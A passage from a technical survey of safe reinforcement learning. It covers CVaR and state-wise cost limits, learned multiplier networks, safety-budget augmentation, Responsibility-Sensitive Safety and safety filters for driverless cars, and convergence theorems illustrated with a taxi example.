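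*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values. It models the tail of the cost distribution and trains more often on the extreme cases already seen. The paper reports significantly fewer violations during training than competing methods, with similar performance. Such a model can estimate how much worse a known kind of accident might get, but it can't predict kinds of accident absent from the data.

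Testing a finished system has the same weakness. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes running a short pilot test and then concentrating further tests where they most affect the CVaR estimate. The paper warns that if the pilot misses a rare outcome with serious consequences, the method assigns too few tests to the part of the system that causes it, and the resulting error can dominate the final estimate.

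For very rare events, a CVaR limit may also add nothing to a limit on the average. *Tail-Influence Sampling* points out that when imperfect runs are rarer than the chosen worst fraction, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. In the taxi example, if fewer than 5% of trips have a near miss, the worst 5% includes every near miss and its average cost is J_c/0.05. A CVaR limit of 0.4 is therefore equivalent to the original limit of 0.02 on average cost. For collisions that happen once in a million trips, CVaR over the worst 5%, or even the worst 0.1%, is the average multiplied by a constant. To separate mild collisions from severe ones, the designer would need a fraction below one in a million, and a batch would need millions of trips to contain even a few that fall in that fraction.

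### States from which safety is possible

Ma and colleagues want the expected cost of an episode that begins in state s to be at most d for every s. The usual limit also averages over starting states, so a car can offset a dangerous junction with a quiet one. Their limit prevents this, but it still averages over what happens after the start, so it allows occasional bad episodes from any state.

From some states, no policy can meet the limit. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is 30 metres from a wall at that speed and can't steer around it, no policy can prevent the crash, although the car hasn't hit anything yet. Ma and colleagues call such a state *infeasible*. A state is *feasible* if at least one policy can meet the limit from there. A sensible requirement is to meet the limit from every feasible starting state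 and to behave as safely as possible from the others.

A *feasibility function* tests whether a policy will stay safe from a given state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function F that is zero or less exactly when the policy, starting from that state, never enters an unsafe one. One example is the discounted number of unsafe steps to come:

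F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′)

Here c(x) is 1 if state x is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and x′ is the next state. If the car's only unsafe step is ten steps away, F is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the danger shows up in F well before the crash. Because F is never negative, requiring F(x) ≤ 0 forces it to be exactly zero. This requirement replaces a separate limit on every future step with one limit per state, and a critic network can learn F the same way it learns to predict ordinary costs.

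### A multiplier for each state

One multiplier can't enforce a separate limit in each state. Suppose a taxi works in the city centre and on the ring road, and must average at most 0.1 near misses per trip in each place. As before, a hasty trip earns 10 and a cautious one earns 6 with no near misses, but hasty driving now causes a near miss on 40% of trips in the centre and 20% on the ring road. The right multiplier is 4/0.4 = 10 in the centre and 4/0.2 = 20 on the ring road.

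With a single penalty between 10 and 20, the taxi always drives hastily on the ring road, which puts it at twice the limit there. In the centre it always drives cautiously, although the limit would let it be hasty on a quarter of its trips. The opposite pattern can also occur. According to Zhang and colleagues, a uniform penalty usually leaves the policy too cautious in safe places and unsafe in dangerous ones.

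With a continuous range of positions and speeds, an algorithm can't store a multiplier for every state. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), the method of Ma and colleagues, trains a neural network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier, λ(s). The policy maximises the average over states of

v(s) − λ(s)(v_c(s) − d)

where v(s) and v_c(s) are the expected reward and expected cost from state s. At the same time, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier network so that λ(s) rises where v_c(s) is above d and falls where it is below. In an infeasible state, v_c(s) stays above d whatever the policy does, so λ(s) keeps rising. The network can thus also serve as a warning system, like the state-dependent multipliers in the motion-planning method SRMPC. In one Safety Gym episode, λ(s) was very high while moving blocks stood in the robot's way. The robot turned and waited, and the multiplier fell quickly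 once the blocks had moved.

Ma and colleagues compared FAC with three algorithms that limit the average. They tested the final policies in 100 episodes on two Safety Gym tasks and called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe.

| Algorithm | Return, Point buttons | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes | Return, Car goals | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
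| FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

On the Car task, PPO-Lagrangian kept its average share of unsafe steps within the 10% limit, but almost half of its episodes exceeded it, which illustrates the objection to averages. FAC had far fewer episodes over the limit but a lower return. Part of that difference is probably due to greater caution overall, since FAC's average was also well below the limit. Testing PPO-Lagrangian with a 6% limit would have been a fairer comparison, but Ma and colleagues did not do this. FAC also used a different underlying training algorithm. An episode in which 9% of steps were unsafe still counted as safe.

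Ma and colleagues also present a theorem that the best reward under their limit is at least as high as under a limit on the average. But when every starting state is feasible, it can't be higher. They prove that any policy that meets the limit from every state also meets it on average, so the stricter limit can only rule out policies.

### Training the multiplier network by regression

FAC oscillates during training, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why using a network to represent the multiplier makes the usual oscillation worse. Networks generalise, so raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. The network may also forget the high multiplier that kept the policy away from a hazard, because the training data contain fewer examples of the hazard once the policy has learned to avoid it.

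Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty like the one in the augmented Lagrangian, so the price of a violation rises before the multiplier network has caught up. It also calculates a target for each sampled state,

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty, and then trains the network to match these targets by ordinary regression, that is, by reducing the squared differences.

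Suppose ρ = 5 and a dangerous state has λ = 2 and F = 0.3, so its target is 2 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5. A safe state nearby has λ = 1 and F = 0, so its target is still 1. FAC's update pushes up the first multiplier and does nothing to stop the second from rising too. ALaM's first regression step can also raise the second multiplier, but later steps bring it back to 1 as long as the targets stay fixed. ALaM takes five of these steps each time it updates the network. It also raises ρ by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5.

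Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of four million steps each. They built ALaM and the competing Lagrangian methods on the same training algorithm, which makes this comparison fairer than FAC's. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its results were more consistent across tasks. FAC and the version with a single multiplier oscillated strongly. PID was steadier but often earned less. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the regression with FAC's kind of update and kept the rest of ALaM, the oscillations increased, so the regression itself seems to reduce them.

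The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot went faster, the area of high multipliers around each obstacle grew in ALaM, because the robot needed more room to brake. At high speeds, FAC's network rated almost every location as dangerous.

These experiments offer only indirect evidence about safety in every state, because Zhang and colleagues report average episode costs rather than the share of episodes with an unsafe event. They also relaxed the limit from F ≤ 0 to F ≤ 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious, which allows roughly a 10% chance of an unsafe step in the near future. Their proof that ALaM finds the best safe policy relies on two assumptions that don't generally hold for neural networks. The network must be able to represent any multiplier exactly, and return and feasibility must vary with the policy in a way that rules out false optima.

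### A safety budget in the state

In some tasks, the total cost of an episode matters more than the cost of any single step, as with an electric car that must reach the next charging station. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, handle such limits without a multiplier. They add the remaining budget, z, to the state:

z_0 = d, and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

The policy receives the usual reward until z falls below zero, and then receives −n at every step, where n is a large number. In the electric car example, the policy's input would include the remaining charge, so it could slow the car when the battery runs low. A policy whose only input is the road can't do this. Because the method changes only the task, developers can use it with PPO, TRPO or most other training algorithms.

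If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected score would stay within the budget with probability 1. In practice n is finite, so a policy can still raise its expected score by risking the penalty. With n = 200, a shortcut that gains one point but has a 0.1% risk of exceeding the budget on the last step incurs an average penalty of only about 0.2 points. A larger n reduces the incentive to take such risks but can make training unstable. In one test, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again.

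On a task where a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, the policies trained with this method stayed within budget in every test episode, while those trained with Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues describe their method's policies as safe with probability 1, but they tested each policy on 100 episodes, and a policy that fails about 3% of the time could still pass all 100. On a harder task with a double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned policies that met the limit on average but favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others, as critics of limits on the average would predict.

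In Safety Gym, Sauté RL still exceeded the limit in a few episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it regularly. A CVaR constraint came fairly close to matching Sauté RL there, but it failed on a robot-arm task, and a significant number of its episodes exceeded the limit.

The budget can vary between episodes. Sootla and colleagues trained one policy with random budgets between 5 and 100, and it could then follow different budgets without retraining. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, but *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a follow-up, finds that changing the initial budget on a schedule can reduce them.

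Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of state for milder limits in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. They penalize only episodes that exceed the budget, and the penalty grows with the episode's cost. A designer can change the form of the penalty to represent limits on the average cost, the probability of exceeding the budget, or CVaR. They prove that a large enough penalty leads to a policy that meets the limit on the average cost.

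They also give an example of how much a strict limit can reduce reward. Two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. If every trip must meet the limit, only the third route is allowed, and the reward is 3. If only the average must meet it, a policy can take one of the first two routes half the time and the third route the other half, for an average reward of 5.5.

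### Learned feasibility and impossible limits

Setting a limit on every state requires the algorithm to learn, from limited experience, which states are feasible. If the critic underestimates F in some state, the limit appears to be met there and the multiplier falls. ALaM makes underestimates less likely by training two cost critics and using the higher estimate, but neither critic can predict a hazard that never occurred in training. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that accurate cost estimates are hard to obtain.

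Errors in the other direction occur because F describes the current policy. A high value of F may mean that no policy is safe from that state, or only that the current policy handles it badly. Ma and colleagues use the size of the multiplier to tell these cases apart. For the Safety Gym tasks, they set the threshold at 2, based on the scale of the rewards and costs. However, a multiplier can pass such a threshold because the policy has been slow to improve.

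A strict enough limit may also leave no feasible policy. A pedestrian can step in front of a moving car at any time, so on an ordinary street every policy that moves the car has some chance of a collision. If the limit is zero, every state on that street is infeasible, every multiplier grows without bound, and the safest behaviour is not to drive. Random policies are also a problem, because a network whose actions follow a bell curve gives some probability to every action, including steering into a wall. It can't satisfy any limit with certainty unless the developer cuts off the extremes or removes the randomness.

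The supporters of strict limits therefore allowed some unsafe behaviour in their experiments. FAC permitted 10% of steps to be unsafe, ALaM relaxed its limit to 0.1, and Sauté RL used a budget of 20 in Safety Gym. The designer still has to choose how much danger is acceptable, but for each state or episode instead of for the average over all of them. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits at every step are hard to learn, and that developers often enforce them with a safety filter outside the learned policy.

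## The view that collision avoidance should not be learned

The methods described so far all learn to avoid danger from experience, and real collisions are too rare to provide much of that experience. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, concluded that a driverless car should learn how to negotiate with other traffic but not how to avoid hitting it. In their design, fixed rules prevent collisions whatever the learned part proposes.

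### The rare-event argument

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. An overtake without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well it went, and an accident scores −r. If a policy has an accident with probability p, accidents lower its expected return by about pr. When pr is small, a reckless policy can gain more from extra overtakes than it loses through accidents. Ordinary scores can differ by as much as 2, so pr must exceed 2 before the penalty is certain to outweigh this difference. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer therefore needs r to be far larger than 1/p.

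Such a penalty makes the return vary enormously between episodes. Accidents contribute p × r² to the average squared return, and nothing else comes close, so

Var(R) ≈ pr²

For p = 10⁻⁹, take r = 10¹⁰, so that accidents lower the expected return by 10. The variance is then about 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, so the standard deviation is about 316,000, even though the return nearly always lies between −1 and 1. Estimating the expected return with a standard error of 1, a tenth of the effect of accidents, would take about 10¹¹ episodes.

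On average, only one in a billion of those episodes would contain an accident, and a run of a billion has a 37% chance of containing none. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied, an episode lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion episodes would take nearly 800 years of driving. They argue that subtracting a baseline (an estimate of the typical return) from each result, a standard way to reduce variance, doesn't help because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

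The argument is weaker if the algorithm can learn about danger from something other than accidents. A designer can attach the cost to near misses, which are far more common, or train in a simulator that runs billions of episodes. A later paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), objects to using either to show that a car is safe. Near misses may not predict accidents in the difficult, rare cases. A simulator that gives accurate accident rates for one policy may also be wrong for the next, for example if the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones. These objections don't rule out learning from either source, but they make it hard to justify a claim as strong as one accident in a billion episodes.

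### A learned multiplier and a cost that almost never occurs

With a primal-dual method, the designer doesn't have to choose r, because the multiplier λ takes its place. PPO-Lagrangian also estimates reward and cost with separate critics, so a huge penalty no longer obscures the reward estimate. But the algorithm still has to measure J_c. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ collisions per episode, estimating the collision rate of a policy at that limit to within about 10% requires around 100 collisions, which again takes about 10¹¹ episodes.

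Improving the policy is even harder. Suppose the current policy collides once in a million episodes, which is 1,000 times the limit, and each training batch has 10,000 episodes. About 99% of batches contain no collision. A cost critic trained only on such batches learns to predict zero everywhere, so every cost advantage A_c is also zero. The update favours actions with a high A_r − λA_c, so when A_c is zero, λ has no effect, however large it is.

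Over many rounds, λ rises towards a suitable value, because the rare batch with a collision raises it far more than the other batches lower it. But even that batch contains only one bad episode from which the policy can learn to avoid collisions. A learned multiplier can therefore set the penalty, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of data. It is much better suited to limiting frequent events, such as hard braking.

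### Learned desires and an unlearned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrated their design with a "double merge", where vehicles arrive from two roads and some from each side have to cross to the other. Every tenth of a second, a learned policy outputs a set of *desires*: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it).

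A planner that involves no learning then turns the desires into a trajectory of ten positions, 0.1 seconds apart. It scores each possible trajectory by how badly it fits the desires and looks for the lowest score. When the label is "give way", for instance, the car should reach the point where the two paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. If the car would get there after 0.8 seconds and the other vehicle after 0.6, the gap is 0.3 seconds too short, which adds 0.3 to the trajectory's score.

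The planner can trade these scores against each other, but its hard constraints always apply. It rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. If the policy wrongly decides to go ahead of a fast car, the planner still can't choose a path into it. A mistake by the policy should therefore lead to an uncomfortable ride or a missed merge instead of a collision, and the policy can train without a very large penalty for accidents.

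To reduce the variance further, they split each decision into a hierarchy. One part of the policy decides whether to change lanes, for example, and another decides how to treat each vehicle. The second part can learn from stretches of two or three seconds instead of the full 25.

The policy first imitated human drivers and then trained in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning and serving as traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and they did not compare it with other methods. The demonstration does not measure how safe the design is. The hard constraints also depend on correct predictions of where other vehicles will go, and the planner covers only the next second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second, the speed in their example, needs longer than that to stop.

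### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The 2017 paper, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, replaces these predictions with explicit assumptions about the worst that other road users may reasonably do. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense driving rules into formulas. For example, a car must not run into the vehicle ahead or cut in recklessly, and must take care where its view is blocked.

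For a car following another, the formula gives the smallest gap at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car brakes hard:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_f.

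Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated this distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). They set ρ to 0.5 seconds, a to 0.3g, b_r to 0.6g and b_f to 1g, where g is gravitational acceleration. The rear car covers 12.9 metres before it responds and another 59.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 31.9 metres. The safe gap is therefore 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it would be about 54 metres.

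When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, if the assumptions hold. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, braking either restores it or stops the car before a collision. The formula identifies safe states, as the learned feasibility functions of Ma and Zhang and their colleagues do, but it is derived from physics instead of training data.

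Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, but RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in one. A car surrounded by motorway traffic can do nothing to stop another car from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid all such situations would be to stay parked. They also prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the RSS rules, but in practice not all of them do.

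The difference between fault and harm matters most for pedestrians. A car with a green light may assume that someone waiting at a crossing will stay on the pavement. If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car can hit them without breaking any RSS rule. A cost function that counts collisions would include this one, regardless of who was responsible.

### How safety filters work

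RSS can act as a *safety filter*, a component outside the learned policy that checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter's purpose as keeping the system out of situations where it may be unable to avoid failure, like the infeasible states of Ma and colleagues. A filter must therefore check an action's consequences beyond the next step.

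When an action fails the check, some filters replace it with one from a trusted backup controller, such as full braking. Others *project* it, replacing it with the closest safe action, so hard acceleration becomes gentle acceleration. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compares its method with both kinds of filter and with Lagrangian training.

Filters also differ in how they check an action:

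- A **shield** uses a simplified model with a finite number of states to work out which actions can lead to danger.
- A **control barrier function** assigns each state a number that falls to zero at the edge of the safe region, and the filter limits how fast that number may fall. If the number is a robot's distance from a wall and may fall by at most half its value per second, the robot may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away but only at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away.
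- A **predictive filter** uses a model of the system to search for a series of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed one, stays within the constraints and ends in a state known to be safe. It applies the first action and then repeats the search.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a predictive filter on a simulated drone. The filter planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and allowed for a measured amount of error in its model.

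A perfect filter would change an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. Oh and colleagues prove that training with such a filter, and keeping it on afterwards, can achieve as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone, so the learner can still do anything a safe policy could do.

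They tested two approximate filters on Safety Gymnasium's Car robot, with five runs on each of two tasks. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some unsafe events, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm that ended each episode at the first unsafe event. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the robot could then stop safely. It allowed no unsafe events even during training, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as those from the other methods. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The filter could use the simulator itself to predict outcomes, the obstacles didn't move, and a stationary robot was always safe, which isn't true of a car on a motorway.

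The backup policies in these experiments were learned, so a filter can include learned parts. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter with PPO, using fixed penalties for breaking a constraint and for changing the proposed action. The rare-event argument applies to a learned filter too, unless an independent check such as a simulation or a proof confirms its decisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar division in its driverless cars, where a separate layer verifies the trajectories a learned model produces.

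### Training with a filter

If a developer trains a policy with PPO-Lagrangian and adds a filter only at deployment, the policy may keep attempting actions that the filter blocks, making the system jerk back and forth (*chattering*). Training with the filter on avoids this mismatch. But if the filter prevents nearly all unsafe events, the measured cost stays below the limit, the multiplier λ falls to zero, and training no longer penalizes the policy for unsafe actions.

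A better cost for this purpose is the size of the filter's corrections. At each step, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted from the reward a fixed α times the squared difference between the proposed and corrected actions. Corrections happen before anything goes wrong and far more often than crashes, so they avoid much of the rare-event problem. A primal-dual method could instead learn α as the multiplier for a constraint on the average correction. The filter would then handle immediate danger, while the penalty would train the policy not to depend on the filter.

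This dependence is a common objection to filters, and the results show how severe it can be. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that went slightly outside the permitted area, and the highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
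| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small α, the policy was almost useless without the filter. Raising α to 10 removed the difference in average return between flying with and without the filter, and barely reduced performance with it on. But all the policies broke constraints when they flew without the filter, so a good return did not mean that they had learned to be safe. During training, about 0.2% of steps broke a constraint with the filter on, compared with 83% for the policy trained without a filter or a penalty.

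*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar effect in the game Snake. With the shield off, the player trained without one did better than all those trained with one, even when the shielded players had lost 100 points for every blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests fading the shield out so that the learner experiences some consequences of its mistakes. This suits tasks where an unsafe event is unfortunate but not disastrous. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend leaving the filter on, which is the obvious choice for a car, but the car then has little protection if the filter fails.

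### Errors in perception

A filter can't keep a safe distance from a vehicle the sensors have missed. It may also brake for a "ghost", an object that isn't there, which is dangerous at high speed when another car is close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one accident caused by such errors in 10⁹ hours of driving, a target they base partly on what they expect the public to accept. Testing a complete system to that standard would take more than 10⁹ hours.

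Their solution is to build three separate sensing systems and go by the majority. If each system has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and likewise of reporting a false one, the probability that the majority is wrong in either way is at most

6cp²

where c allows for errors that coincide more often than chance would predict. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Developers could then test each system on the order of 10⁵ hours of driving.

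The calculation depends heavily on c. If two systems fail together 100 times as often as chance would predict, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 60 times the target. Measuring c directly would mean waiting for joint failures, which are as rare as the accidents that the calculation was meant to avoid waiting for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely instead on differences between the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there.

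*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS for inaccurate measurements. The car may take an action only if it would be safe in every version of the scene that fits the sensors' reported uncertainty. If the vehicle ahead could be anywhere between 40 and 44 metres away, the car must act as if the distance were 40 metres. This doesn't help if the actual scene falls outside the reported uncertainty.

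### Wrong assumptions about braking

The proof that a car will never hit the one in front fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Koopman and colleagues list ways this could happen, such as better brakes or tyres fitted after purchase, or a boulder that falls into the front car's path. The rear car may also brake less well than assumed, because its brakes are wet or its wheels are on ice just beside the cleared tracks the front car is using.

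The safe distance is sensitive to these assumptions. In the example at 25 metres per second, it is 19.3 metres if the front car can brake at no more than 0.6g, 40.5 metres if it can brake at 1g and 72.4 metres if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which would make the assumptions public, though they could still be wrong.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula itself. It compares only where the two cars stop, so the distance it gives can be too short to prevent a collision before then. If the rear car can brake at 1g and the front car at only 0.3g, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, although the rear car could hit the front one while still reacting. Their corrected formula gives 1.4 metres.

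### Excess caution

A car that always allowed for the worst case would be unusable. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05g while the front car can brake at 1g, the safe distance is about 695 metres, which nobody would accept on a dry road in summer. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that although a child could run out from behind any parked car, treating every one as certain to hide a child would bring traffic to a standstill.

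They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving safety separately for each. The car then needs the 695-metre gap only when there may be ice. They accept that this leaves some uncertainty, because the car may choose the wrong category. But icy roads are far more common than collisions, so developers can measure how often a car fails to recognise them.

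Filters in other fields can also be too cautious. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows one that keeps a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag but also stops it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes this to filters that do nothing until the last moment and then take over completely, and proposes one that corrects more smoothly. For cars, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) mentions a version of RSS that counts swerving as well as braking as a way to avoid a collision, which allows much smaller gaps between cars.

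Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce return, but this is only a partial reply because they compare the filtered policy with the best policy that never fails. A policy that accepts a small risk may achieve a higher return than either. A perfect filter also can't exist on a public road without assumptions about other drivers.

How cautious a filter can be also depends on how it intervenes. Ordinary emergency braking systems brake hard at the last moment, so manufacturers tune them to avoid false alarms and accept that they will miss some real dangers. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) suggests braking gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. A false alarm then does little harm, so the system can respond to weaker evidence of danger.

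## What has been proved about violations during and after training

Theorems about primal-dual methods concern a policy's expected cost, whereas the proof for RSS concerns individual trips. Some of the primal-dual theorems apply only to the average of all the policies in training, others to the final policy, and a few to every policy during training.

Most of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps per episode, and an algorithm that starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. In each of K episodes, the algorithm chooses a policy, runs it once and updates its estimates. The theorems bound how fast the total violation and the *regret* grow with K. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy within the cost limit. If either total grows more slowly than K, its average per episode shrinks towards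 zero.

### Averages over the whole of training

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed four algorithms. Each one estimates the costs, rewards and transition probabilities, with a margin of error for each estimate. It plans as if rewards were as high and costs as low as those margins allow, which leads it to try actions it has rarely tried before. The margin for an action tried n times shrinks roughly like 1/√n. If the excess cost in episode k is about 1/√k, the total after K episodes is about 2√K. The total would be about 200 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.02 per episode, and about 2,000 after a million, an average of 0.002.

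All four algorithms have bounds on regret and violation that grow like √K. For the two that use Lagrange multipliers, however, the bounds apply only to soft sums, in which rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. Efroni and colleagues call this "cancellation of errors".

Soft violation cancels out over each of the taxi's cycles (0.08 − 4 × 0.02 = 0). Regret also cancels out, because the four cautious rounds each earn 0.8 less than the best compliant policy and the hasty round earns 3.2 more. By both measures the taxi has nothing left to learn, although it never uses the best compliant policy.

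Dividing the soft violation by K gives the excess cost of the averaged policy, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider such guarantees undesirable for safety-critical uses because any one stored policy may far exceed the limit, as the taxi's hasty policy does.

The other two algorithms solve a linear program, similar to Derman and Klein's, before each episode. Their plans always meet the limit under the optimistic estimates, so they exceed it only because of errors in those estimates, which shrink with experience. This gives them a √K bound on hard violation too. Better estimates would not help the taxi, which goes through its cycle even though every cost is known exactly. But linear programs become very slow to solve as the number of states grows, and Efroni and colleagues left open whether a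 Lagrangian method could have an equally strong guarantee.

### Zero violation from a tighter limit

Some papers prove "zero violation" by training with a stricter limit than the real one. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, replace the limit d with d − κ, so the policy still stays within d if the training error is smaller than κ. The margin κ shrinks as the number of samples grows. They prove that the method can come within ε of the best reward, with no violation, using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The best earlier result of this kind needed a number proportional to 1/ε⁵.

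The guarantee covers a single policy, which the algorithm calculates at the end by averaging the action frequencies x(s, a) from all its rounds. This is more practical than storing every policy, but it requires a table with a frequency for every state and action. The guarantee holds only on average over training runs, so a particular run may produce a policy that exceeds the limit. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can start from any state and action.

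Suppose a developer trains the taxi with a limit of 0.01 instead of the real limit of 0.02, again with η = 100. Each hasty round now raises λ by 9 and each cautious round lowers it by 1, so the cycle has one hasty round and nine cautious ones. The averaged policy has a cost of 0.01, well within the real limit, and a reward of 6.4. But one policy in ten is still hasty, with a cost five times the real limit. With a training limit of 0.001, one policy in a hundred would be hasty.

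Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, shrink the margin as training proceeds and prove that soft violation then stays below a fixed bound, however long training lasts. But the margin in one round can still offset an excess in another, so this bound also allows a cycle like the taxi's.

### How regularisation stops the oscillation

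The taxi keeps switching policies because the best policy changes abruptly from hasty to cautious when λ passes 40. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to the Lagrangian to prevent such jumps:

J_r − λ(J_c − d) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2)

H(π) is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how random its actions are. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and highest for one that chooses every action equally often. The designer sets τ, the strength of this *regularisation*.

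Lu and colleagues explain that the dual function has no well-defined slope at values of λ where policies tie for best. Adding an entropy term to the objective gives each λ exactly one best policy, so the slope exists everywhere.

To see the effect on the taxi, let p be its share of hasty trips and ignore the λ² term for now. The best p for a given λ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((0.1λ − 4)/τ))

With τ = 0.5, p is 50% at λ = 40 and falls smoothly to the correct value of 20% at λ = 46.9. Starting again from λ = 1 with η = 100, training now goes as follows.

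| Round | λ | Share of hasty trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 32.4 | 82% |
| 6 | 38.6 | 57% |
| 7 | 42.3 | 39% |
| 8 | 44.2 | 30% |
| 10 | 45.8 | 24% |
| 20 | 46.9 | 20% |

The taxi settles at the right mixture instead of cycling around it. Since λ only rises, the total excess over the limit is (46.9 − 1)/100, or about 0.46. Without entropy, hard violation exceeds this total within 30 rounds and keeps growing.

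The λ² term stabilises λ, but it also introduces an error. It changes the update to

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d))

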